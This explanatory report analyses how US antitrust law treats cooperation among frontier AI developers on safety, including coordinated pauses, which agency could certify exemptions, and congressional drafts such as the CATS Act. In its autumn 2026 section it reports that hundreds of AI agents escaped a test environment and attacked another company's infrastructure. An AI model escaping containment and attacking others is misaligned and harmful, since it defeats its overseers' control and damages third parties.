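# Which federal agency should certify antitrust exemptions for AI safety agreements

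## Why would an AI safety agreement need antitrust clearance?

US antitrust law protects competition between businesses. Its oldest federal statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, makes it illegal for rivals to agree to fix prices, divide up customers or hold back production. This ban became a practical problem in 2026 for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Several of them want to cooperate on safety by warning one another of attacks, running the same tests and, in the most ambitious proposals, slowing down together. A promise among competitors to slow down comes very close to what the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

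Congress can remove the problem with an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that certain conduct does not violate the antitrust laws. It can also make the exemption depend on certification, an agency's decision, before the conduct begins, that a particular agreement qualifies. Candidates to certify agreements include the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a new AI regulator and the national security agencies. The certifying agency's workload would depend on how much safety cooperation the law already allows.

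### What Section 1 forbids, and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade", whatever form they take. Because a literal reading would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, the Supreme Court has long held that the law reaches only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of agreements to slow AI development. Some conduct is illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement existed, the defendants cannot defend it by citing its market effects or their good intentions. This category includes price fixing, bid rigging, market allocation and "naked" limits on output, which serve no purpose except to reduce competition. Courts judge most other restraints under the more lenient rule of reason, examining the restraint, its history and the reasons for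 it, and weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They normally apply this rule to limits that a genuine joint project needs in order to work.

Under the rule of reason, a defendant may justify a restraint by showing that it makes competition work better, for instance by making a new product possible, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended an ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would push its members toward cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defense. AI developers would want to make more or less the same argument about a race to build more capable models.

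Four groups can bring antitrust cases, and one group's promise not to sue or prosecute does not bind the others. The Justice Department can sue in civil court or prosecute, with penalties of up to ten years in prison for individuals and fines for companies that can reach $100 million or more. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents under federal law, and can also sue under their states' antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs, usually customers or competitors, can recover three times their losses plus attorneys' fees, and each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the whole sum. The Supreme Court regards this spread of enforcers as deliberate and, according to a U.S. Department of Justice speech, called states and private parties "an integral part of the congressional plan".

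### Threat warnings, common tests and coordinated delay

Sharing threat information carries the least antitrust risk. For example, a developer might notice a criminal group using its model to write malware and send its rivals the pattern to look for. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC jointly stated that properly designed sharing of this sort was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An article on Mondaq, which republishes legal commentary, notes that the statement concerned technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs, output or strategic plans. The same reasoning extends fairly easily to model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but it would not cover a warning that also contained the sender's release schedule.

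Common tests and standards carry more risk, because whoever writes a test can design it to disadvantage a competitor. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards, which often help buyers, but they punish abuse. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its model code, claiming that plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic-conduit maker sued and won $3.8 million in damages before tripling, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a blog post critical of the AI companies, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold for frontier models gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. For example, a test designed around models that run only on their maker's servers could be impossible to pass for a developer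 that lets anyone download its models.

The arrangement most exposed to antitrust challenge is coordinated delay, in which rival developers agree to postpone or limit the training, testing or release of AI models. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, described such a scheme before the 2026 debate. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When one model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers, once told, pause related work too, until they have met agreed safety thresholds. In a hypothetical case, referred to below as the example agreement, three frontier developers agree to hold back any model above a set capability for up to 90 days, until it passes a shared test.

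During those 90 days, customers cannot buy a product that at least one of the three firms would otherwise have sold them. The leading firm loses some of its lead, and in exchange no signatory can overtake it. All three keep selling their older models without a better one to compete against. Holland & Knight describes an output restriction as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production, and the example agreement is designed to limit pace. The antitrust concern grows if the firms also cap computing power for training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI, both of which have been discussed as possible subjects of coordination.

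A defense lawyer could argue that the delay, which is short and tied to a test, is a necessary part of a joint testing project, and that the rule of reason should therefore apply. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule even to a limit on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, though it then struck the limit down. But each of the three developers could run the test and wait for the result without promising the others anything, which weakens this defense. Holland & Knight expects courts to treat a pledge to slow development collectively very differently from a pledge to invest jointly in safety research while each firm sets its own timeline. No court has yet ruled on an AI slowdown agreement, so a lawyer can call the risk of per se treatment serious but cannot predict how a case would end.

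The legal risk also depends on how the delay comes about. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Two of them, a collective agreement and a single auditor whose findings stop every developer, would call for an exemption because they need a promise between rivals. Rivals need no such promise when each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure or when a statute requires the pause.

### What the cooperative research statute already gives

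Congress has eased antitrust law for joint projects before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act began in 1984 as a statute for joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, so they cannot condemn it as per se illegal. If the parties also notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins over conduct covered by the notice collects only actual damages. A proven loss of $100 million then costs the venture $100 million, plus interest and costs, instead of $300 million. The agencies publish a notice of the venture but do not approve it.

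Holland & Knight calls this protection partial, and it covers almost no coordinated delay. The statute's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their own products. It also excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably necessary to protect proprietary information. The Act would protect three developers who build a test together, but probably not their promise to withhold models until those models pass. The 2004 extension protects a standards organization but not the companies that take part in it, which matters for common tests. Even a venture that fully qualifies can lose a case, pay damages and be ordered to stop.

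### Guidance, notice filing, certification and exemption

People who ask for "clarity" or a "safe harbor" may mean any of four arrangements. The Mondaq article warns against using such terms interchangeably, because each arrangement offers different protection.

| Form of comfort | How it works | Protection against private and state suits | Must an agency decide whether the agreement qualifies? |
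|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | An agency explains how it reads the law, in general or in reply to a firm's question | None, though a court may find it persuasive | No; the agency states only its own enforcement view |
| Notice filing | Firms tell an agency about the agreement, and a statute then protects them | Whatever the statute grants, such as single damages | No |
| Certification | An agency decides in advance that a particular agreement qualifies for an exemption | Full, if the statute covers those suits | Yes |
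| Outright exemption | A statute describes the protected conduct, and firms judge for themselves whether they fit | Full, if a court later agrees that they fit | No |

Guidance can clarify the law but not change it. The Mondaq article illustrates this with a January 2025 FTC statement on the labor exemption, in which the Commission interpreted a protection for workers that Congress had already enacted. An agency that wanted to protect a coordinated delay would have no such statute to interpret.

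An outright exemption needs no agency because courts apply it when somebody sues. Congress wrote one in 2015 for companies that exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures, and it works tolerably well on paper because a threat indicator is easy to define. A coordinated delay is harder to define, because almost any wording broad enough to cover three developers who delay a model because they fear it would also cover three who delay it to sell their old models for another quarter. A court would have to examine the particular agreement years afterward, or an agency would have to examine it beforehand. Certification is therefore most useful for coordinated delay, and perhaps for the more restrictive kinds of common test.

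### The dispute of autumn 2026

The argument became public on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and eventually reaching a global arrangement. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and, in a footnote, mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers as possible remedies.

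The scope of his request is open to interpretation. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as wanting "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Miller (2026), an antitrust lawyer, interpreted this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. A waiver for conversations would protect the firms during those discussions but do little for them once they had agreed to wait. By October 7 the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

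OpenAI's position mostly does not conflict with Amodei's, though it sounds opposed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on September 15 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane was describing conduct with relatively low antitrust risk, close to the information sharing that the CATS Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would exempt.

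Current and former antitrust officials were unreceptive. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking at Georgetown University on the same day as Lehane, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, because regulation keeps newcomers out and an exemption lets the existing companies cooperate. He presented this as a personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Lina Khan, his predecessor and a frequent critic of large technology companies, argued that existing law deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because "the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work".

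Stanley Woodward, the Associate Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. On September 17 he promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that the administration was also considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats.

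Early on, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, told the companies to stop pretending that the law needed suspending so that they could form a cartel, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust specialists whom the business lobby had assembled. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many welcomed guidance, including prompt answers to requests for business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. One contributor cited the *Professional Engineers* decision to argue that weighing safety against lost competition is beyond the antitrust agencies'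 remit and expertise. The Chamber gave no names or vote counts, so the panel is better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

### Is an exemption necessary at all?

The skeptics of antitrust clearance have a good case. Antitrust law already allows warnings about threats and, under the rule of reason, joint testing. A developer that fears its own model can hold it back on its own. OpenAI did so in 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after the Hugging Face attack. If all developers need to wait, Congress can order them to, and a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its rivals. Amodei himself, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reproduces, called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, since it also covers unwilling companies. The Antitrust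 Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review these laws, put the burden of proof on anyone seeking a new immunity. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reflections Antitrust Modernization Commission Report and Recommendations*, proponents should show that their goal is worth more than the competition it displaces, and that immunity is the least restrictive way to reach it.

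This case is strongest on threat warnings and common tests, and addresses coordinated delay less directly. Kanter and Khan argue that three rivals do not need to agree to withhold their models, not that such an agreement would be lawful. Whether they are right depends on how far a single developer will slow down while others keep going, and on whether Congress will legislate in time.

A company lawyer reviewing the example agreement would find that the FTC chairman has publicly expressed suspicion and that the Justice Department has offered to talk. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration among competitors are no longer in force. According to AI Central, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had issued no replacement after a public consultation closed in May 2026. Even a favorable letter from the federal agencies would not prevent a suit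 by a state attorney general or a class action. Because the company could face triple damages, the lawyer would probably advise against the delay, and might also cut back the joint testing to be safe. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI labs can work together on safety standards.

There is little evidence that this caution has blocked useful work. Three of the largest developers were talking for weeks without a waiver, and as of mid-September nobody had taken up Woodward's offer. Private suits over a delay would be difficult, because a customer would have to prove what it lost by not having a model that nobody had sold. But a plausible claim could still give opposing lawyers access to years of internal messages about model plans, and the Mondaq article says aggressive litigants may try. Even generous guidance cannot prevent that. Only Congress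 can bar the private and state claims, and it would then have to decide whether firms get that protection by meeting a statutory description, filing a notice or persuading an agency.

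## What would the certifying agency have to judge?

If Congress chooses certification, the difficulty of the agency's job would depend on what the developers had agreed to do. The example agreement needs definite terms to serve as a test case. The terms below are fictional, but most have counterparts in real proposals.

### The terms of the example agreement

The three parties make the three most capable closed models, which customers can use only through the maker's own service. A model crosses the parties' capability threshold if it can break into a simulated company network without human help. No party may release a model above the threshold until it passes a shared test of its safeguards, which an outside laboratory runs from a fixed script. The wait ends after 90 days even if the model is still failing. Training continues during the wait. The laboratory may inspect each party's records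 to confirm that nobody has released early.

Anthropic has said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines these requirements from the antitrust side. In this agreement, the threshold triggers the pause, a pass or the 90th day lifts it, and the laboratory adjudicates. Ninety days is a realistic length. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that a recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before release, and that earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. The fixed limit keeps the restriction modest, but a dangerous model could go on sale on the 91st day, so the agency would be approving time for repairs that might not work.

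The agreement does not bind rivals that are smaller developers of closed models or that publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Just Security cites, found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities in mid-2026. If open-weight developers kept advancing at the same pace, a 90-day wait would use up between two fifths and three quarters of the closed models' lead.

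### Four judgments

The agency would have to judge whether the risk is real, whether the restriction reduces that risk, how much the restriction harms competition, whom it shuts out, and whether its true purpose is safety.

A model that breaks into a simulated network is dangerous only if criminals can get past its safeguards and gain something they could not get from models already on the market. To judge this, the agency needs people who can run capability tests and people who know how attackers work. They need access to unreleased models, with safeguards on and off, as well as incident reports and probably some classified intelligence. Developers have not given even one another that much. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models in 2025, they tested only models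 that were already public. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

Even if the danger is real, the 90-day delay helps only if the developers can use it, for example to strengthen the model's refusals or to give software makers time to fix flaws the model can exploit. The agency would need the developers' repair plans and evidence of how long earlier repairs took. It would also need an estimate of what each firm would do without the agreement, because the agreement adds nothing if all three would have waited anyway.

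The agency would also have to judge how an agreement affects developers outside it. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. But the delay might also slow some of these developers, because they advance by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one, and they cannot distill a model they cannot access. To decide which effect is larger, the agency would need data from companies that have not applied for an exemption and have little reason to help.

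Antitrust economists have more experience judging the harm to competition, which they would estimate from prices, contracts, sales forecasts and release schedules. The federal guidelines withdrawn in 2024 simplified this analysis by presuming that a collaboration under the rule of reason was lawful if its members together held no more than 20% of each affected market, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. Three leading frontier developers would almost certainly exceed that limit.

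Exclusion is harder to assess because an agreement could help or hurt the companies outside it. They can sell while the leaders wait, but they lose if buyers treat the shared test as a minimum requirement that only closed models can pass, or if the parties learn something useful and keep it to themselves. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a powerful model so that they could strengthen their defenses. ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, raised a similar worry that these organizations could secure their systems before their rivals could.

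To judge purpose, investigators would read internal messages, question executives and check whether each firm had a model ready to release. A firm whose next model is four months away gives up nothing by promising to wait 90 days, and it benefits if the leader waits. The details of a restriction can also reveal a motive. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck damaged the road either way, but only a truck running between stations competed with the railroad. The economist George Stigler cited these limits in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) as plain evidence of the railroads' influence. The equivalent in the example agreement would be a delay that stopped sales to customers but let the three firms use the same models in their own products.

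### A break-even calculation

The agency must then weigh the risk against the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs customers and the wider economy $3 billion, and that it would prevent a cyberattack that would do $60 billion of damage. Let *p* be the chance that the attack would happen without the delay. On average the delay averts *p* × $60 billion of harm, so approval pays only when

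*p* × $60 billion > $3 billion, or *p* > 5%.

Now suppose that one expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 10%.

| Estimate of the chance (all figures invented) | Average harm averted | Harm averted minus $3 billion cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, the first expert | $1.2 billion | –$1.8 billion | Refuse |
| 10%, the second expert | $6 billion | +$3 billion | Approve |
| 6%, their ordinary average | $3.6 billion | +$0.6 billion | Approve |
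| 4.5%, their geometric mean | $2.7 billion | –$0.3 billion | Refuse |

The two experts could agree on every other fact and still reach opposite decisions. Using the ordinary average of their estimates would lead to approval, while using the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, would lead to refusal. Nobody can check either estimate against a long record of similar events, as an insurer can with house fires.

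A better estimate of the cost would not help much either. The experts disagree at any cost between $1.2 billion and $6 billion, so correcting the figure from $3 billion to $4 billion changes neither expert's answer. How well the delay works matters more. If it would prevent the attack only half the time, the break-even chance doubles to 10%, and even the more worried expert has no reason to prefer approval.

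The formula treats a $60 billion catastrophe as twenty times as bad as a $3 billion cost. Congress could tell the agency to give catastrophes extra weight, which would make an exemption easier to justify. The applicants' purpose is not in the formula, but it affects how far the agency can trust the numbers, since the applicants would supply most of them.

### Why antitrust agencies do not do this now

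Courts hearing antitrust cases refuse to make this calculation. The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. The trial court struck down the ban without determining whether bidding led to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because the rule of reason covers only a restraint's effect on competitive conditions.

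The Court used an English case from 1711 to explain what does count. The seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the same area, and the promise was reasonable because it made businesses easier to sell. Safer buildings are not that kind of benefit. The Court applied the same reasoning in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), which *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* (2021) recounts. Dentists had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers who wanted to check whether treatment was necessary, and the Court did not let them defend the agreement by claiming that it protected the quality of care.

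Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause because the harm would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the model. This distinguishes a pause from the dentists' case more than from the engineers' case, since people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer, and the Court still refused to make an exception for public safety. In a separate opinion in the engineers' case, Justice Blackmun wanted to leave more flexibility for the ethics rules of learned professions, but AI companies would struggle to qualify as one.

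The antitrust agencies enforce the same law. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then head of the Antitrust Division, said he was open to "creative solutions" on AI but that the core mission was to stop unlawful collaboration and promote competition, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. One of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted warned that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, people will soon seek the same treatment for other social and economic goals. Congress can override the *Professional Engineers* rule for AI agreements, since the Court was interpreting a statute. But the certifier would then have to judge whether a safety benefit justifies a loss of competition, which antitrust agencies do not now do. An antitrust agency that took on the job would have to weigh an argument its lawyers normally ask courts to ignore.

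### Seven tests for comparing agencies

The four judgments require two kinds of expertise. The agency must also be able to decide honestly and in time, and to keep what it learns secret.

| Test | What to ask of each agency |
|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Can its staff test frontier models and judge whether a delay would make them safer? |
| Competition expertise | Can it estimate what customers and excluded rivals lose, and investigate motives? |
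| Independence | Can its officials refuse the president or a member of Congress and keep their jobs? |
| Resistance to capture | Can it refuse the developers, and does it hear from firms outside the agreement? |
| Speed | Can it decide while the delay would still be useful? |
| Confidentiality | Can it protect model details, trade secrets and intelligence, including from the other parties? |
| Fit with existing AI oversight | Does it already receive test results and incident reports, and would its decisions be consistent with the government's other demands on developers? |

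An agency can be independent of politicians and still be captured, meaning that it drifts toward serving the firms it oversees. It could stand up to the White House, for example, while depending on the industry for its information and future staff.

Stigler's classic theory of capture holds that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. A few producers with a great deal at stake organize more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Apart from money, established firms most want the state to control the entry of new rivals. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

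His statistics support a milder claim. He compared truck weight limits across the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads specialized in long hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railroads evidently had influence, but so did farmers, and better roads can carry heavier trucks. A later assessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming among the article's core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post on the work of the economist Sam Peltzman, describes a less absolute version, in which rules that improve safety can still harm competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small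 ones, and many smaller banks closed under the costs of the 2010 financial reforms.

A certificate would be worth less to its holders than an airline route was, because developers without one could still sell. It would become much more valuable if government buyers or legislators later required the shared test. Peltzman's examples suggest that small developers could suffer even if everyone at the agency were honest and the test were sound.

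### Where the tests conflict

Speed conflicts with almost everything else. According to Just Security, the Justice Department and the FTC often take months to give advance opinions under existing procedures, which is too slow for a 90-day delay. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation institute, that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length would grow by about two thirds during a 90-day review. The agency could save time by approving the whole scheme before any model crosses the threshold, but it would have to judge the risk of models that did not yet exist.

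Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. A detailed account of what a model can do to a company network could help attackers, so the agency would have to keep much of its evidence confidential. Smaller and open-weight developers, who have the strongest motive to expose a self-serving agreement, could not challenge evidence they had not seen.

Relying on technical experts risks capture, because many of the people who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to, or hope to. An agency that already tests the developers' models would know the most and could act fastest. But if it had helped write the shared test, it would be reviewing its own work, and if developers gave it access to their models voluntarily, it could lose that access by refusing them a certificate.

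## Whom do the bills in Congress put in charge?

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress wrote three versions of an exemption for AI safety agreements, including coordinated delays. All three give the Justice Department the leading role, but none would have it certify agreements. Developers would notify the department of a delay and could begin it at once.

### Three drafts in five weeks

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, wrote his version as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures. The text, dated June 18, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a revised version for the Senate's defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later, they joined Latta and Representative George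 Whitesides, a California Democrat, in introducing a standalone bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or CATS Act.

| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Schiff–Banks amendment, July 13 | CATS Act, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Same as Latta | Coordinating a delay and agreeing to it |
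| Waiting period or approval | None | None | None |
| Who must prove good faith and exclusive purpose | The companies | The companies | The companies |
| Who may seek an injunction under the draft | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| What defeats the exemption, if the companies prove their purpose | A finding of bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts, by either agency | The same finding, by the Attorney General | Proof in court that the conduct is likely to raise overall AI security risk; this permits an injunction only |

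Latta's delay clause covers companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, so a plaintiff could argue that it protects the exchange but not the promise to wait. The CATS Act also covers companies that "enter into agreements", as the three developers in the example agreement have done.

Latta's version gives the agencies more power after the fact. The exemption ends if the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that the companies are not acting in good faith or are "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Read literally, this lets either agency end the protection on its own. Private plaintiffs could then sue for triple damages over a delay that the other agency did not object to. The draft has no procedure for settling such a disagreement, and it is unclear whether a court could overturn the finding. Of all the drafts, this one comes closest to certification,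 but the agencies could only withdraw protection, and they could do so at any time.

Under the CATS Act the Attorney General must win in court. The FTC could still sue under its own statute, but it would receive no notices, and the companies could raise the exemption as a defense.

### The six covered risks

A delay qualifies only if it addresses a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The CATS Act lists six:

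- The theft, distillation, development or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- Substantial help in making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure that is likely to have a significant effect on security, public health or safety.
- A substantial loss of the ability of developers, users or government to monitor, control or shut down an AI system.
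- AI that improves AI on its own and so creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- Unauthorized access to AI that creates a substantial risk of those harms or benefits one of the four countries.

The example agreement would qualify under the weapons item, because its threshold is the ability to break into a company network. Agreements meant to hold back chatbots until they were safer for teenagers, or to slow job losses, would not qualify. Latta's version also counted infrastructure failures that affected "national economic security". The CATS Act omits that phrase, which a company could have stretched to cover commercial damage.

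The act sets no maximum length for a delay. It would also let companies agree to limit training, testing or development, not just to delay releases.

### Notice without approval

The three developers' notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but it would not need to include test results, repair plans or sales forecasts. They could start the delay the day they sent it. The Antitrust Division would have no duty to reply, and its silence would give the companies no legal protection. Congress could have required a wait without requiring approval, as it does in merger law, where companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and usually wait 30 days before they complete the deal.

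If a customer sued two years later, each developer would have to prove that, more likely than not, it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. No more than "an insubstantial part" of the action could serve any other purpose. Commercial firms would find that hard to prove. An executive might sincerely fear a model, be relieved that a competitor has to wait, and write both in the same message. Because each company must prove its own purpose, one that benefited from the delay because its next model was four months away could lose the defense while its partners kept it.

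State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would face this defense too. The drafts use the definition of "antitrust laws" from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers federal antitrust statutes and state antitrust laws to the extent that the state laws are consistent with federal law. The CATS Act adds that they are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". The exemption therefore probably covers most state antitrust claims, though a plaintiff suing under a state law stricter than federal law could argue that the claim is not exempt. State consumer protection and AI safety laws would still apply in full.

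Outsiders might never learn of a delay, because the Justice Department would have to withhold the notices from the public. It could use them only for the injunction suits that the act authorizes. Under the cooperative research statute, by contrast, the agencies publish a notice of each venture. A smaller developer that wanted to challenge the example agreement would depend on the three companies to announce it, or on a leak.

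The Senate bill's ban on price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts limits only the information-sharing half of the exemption, although the sponsors' press release, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting these practices. The delay clause has no such ban, but it would do little to protect price-fixing because it covers only limits on AI itself. However, developers could agree to release a model only to selected customers, which might shut out the rest much as a boycott would. They would then have to defend the agreement by proving its purpose.

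Just Security considers abuse of the exemption highly unlikely, given the burden of proof, the required internal controls and the Attorney General's power to sue. Its authors contributed to the bill through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. The burden of proof deters cartels, but it also deters honest companies. A lawyer advising one of the three developers could not promise that a jury would find the company's purpose exclusive, so the act offers much less certainty about a delay than about a threat warning. Advance approval could provide that certainty if the statute made it binding on courts.

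### A security question for antitrust lawyers

Section 4(b)(2) of the CATS Act gives the Attorney General another way to stop a delay. Even if the companies prove their good faith and exclusive purpose, a court may order them to stop if the Attorney General shows that their conduct is "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in covered risks. The Attorney General must also show that the delay would violate antitrust law without the exemption, which is probably easier when three leading companies agree to withhold products. The provision permits only an injunction, so a court could use it to make companies that sincerely misjudged the risk end the delay, but not to make them pay damages.

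The word "overall" requires a court to compare very different risks. The example agreement would reduce the chance that criminals use a new model to break into networks. But the government might argue that it also helps China, whose development of AI in a threatening way is itself a covered risk. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

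The developers would reply that Chinese laboratories cannot distill a model that nobody has released. They would add that if a Chinese model would arrive on the same date with or without the delay, a shorter American lead does not make that model more likely to exist. The shorter lead matters only if Americans would have used the withheld models to defend themselves in the meantime. To settle the dispute, a court would need evidence about Chinese training methods, the speed of software repairs and the value of AI in cyber defense.

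The act gives the Antitrust Division no technical staff and does not require it to consult an agency that has them. The Division could probably show a notice to CAISI for help with a lawsuit, because the secrecy clause allows that use, but CAISI could not use the notice in its own testing program. The Division would also have to investigate, find experts and persuade a judge before the 90-day delay ended.

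The cost to customers does not count in this test. In the break-even example, the expert who put the chance of an attack at 2% would have refused approval because of the cost. Under the CATS Act, the agreement would pass because it lowers the risk a little. The cost would matter only as evidence of another motive. The companies have to prove their purpose and the Attorney General may dispute the effect on security, but nobody weighs the harm to customers or excluded rivals. Latta's version would have let the agencies consider that harm.

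### Where the cybersecurity model stops

The 2015 law grew out of a similar worry, as lawyers had been advising companies against sharing cyber threat information with competitors. The agencies' 2014 statement did not remove the doubt, and Congress passed the exemption 20 months later. According to Just Security, the law may not have changed much about what was legal, but it greatly improved certainty.

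The information-sharing half of the CATS Act follows this model closely, and there is some evidence that it is needed. Meserole testified that Forum members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. His members would benefit from an exemption, but his testimony is more specific than the evidence that antitrust law has blocked a useful delay.

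The 2015 law has no provision for coordinated delay, because companies can exchange warnings or help a competitor against an attack without withholding a product. It also states that it does not permit exchanges of "information regarding future competitive planning". The CATS Act copies most of the 2015 law's list of forbidden conduct but omits those words, so it might protect a warning that disclosed the sender's release schedule if the warning served a security purpose.

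The 2015 law was also temporary. By December 2025 it was running on an extension that would expire on January 30, 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. None of the three AI drafts has an expiry date, so Congress would have no scheduled occasion to review how companies had used the exemption. Outside researchers could not easily do this review themselves because the notices are secret.

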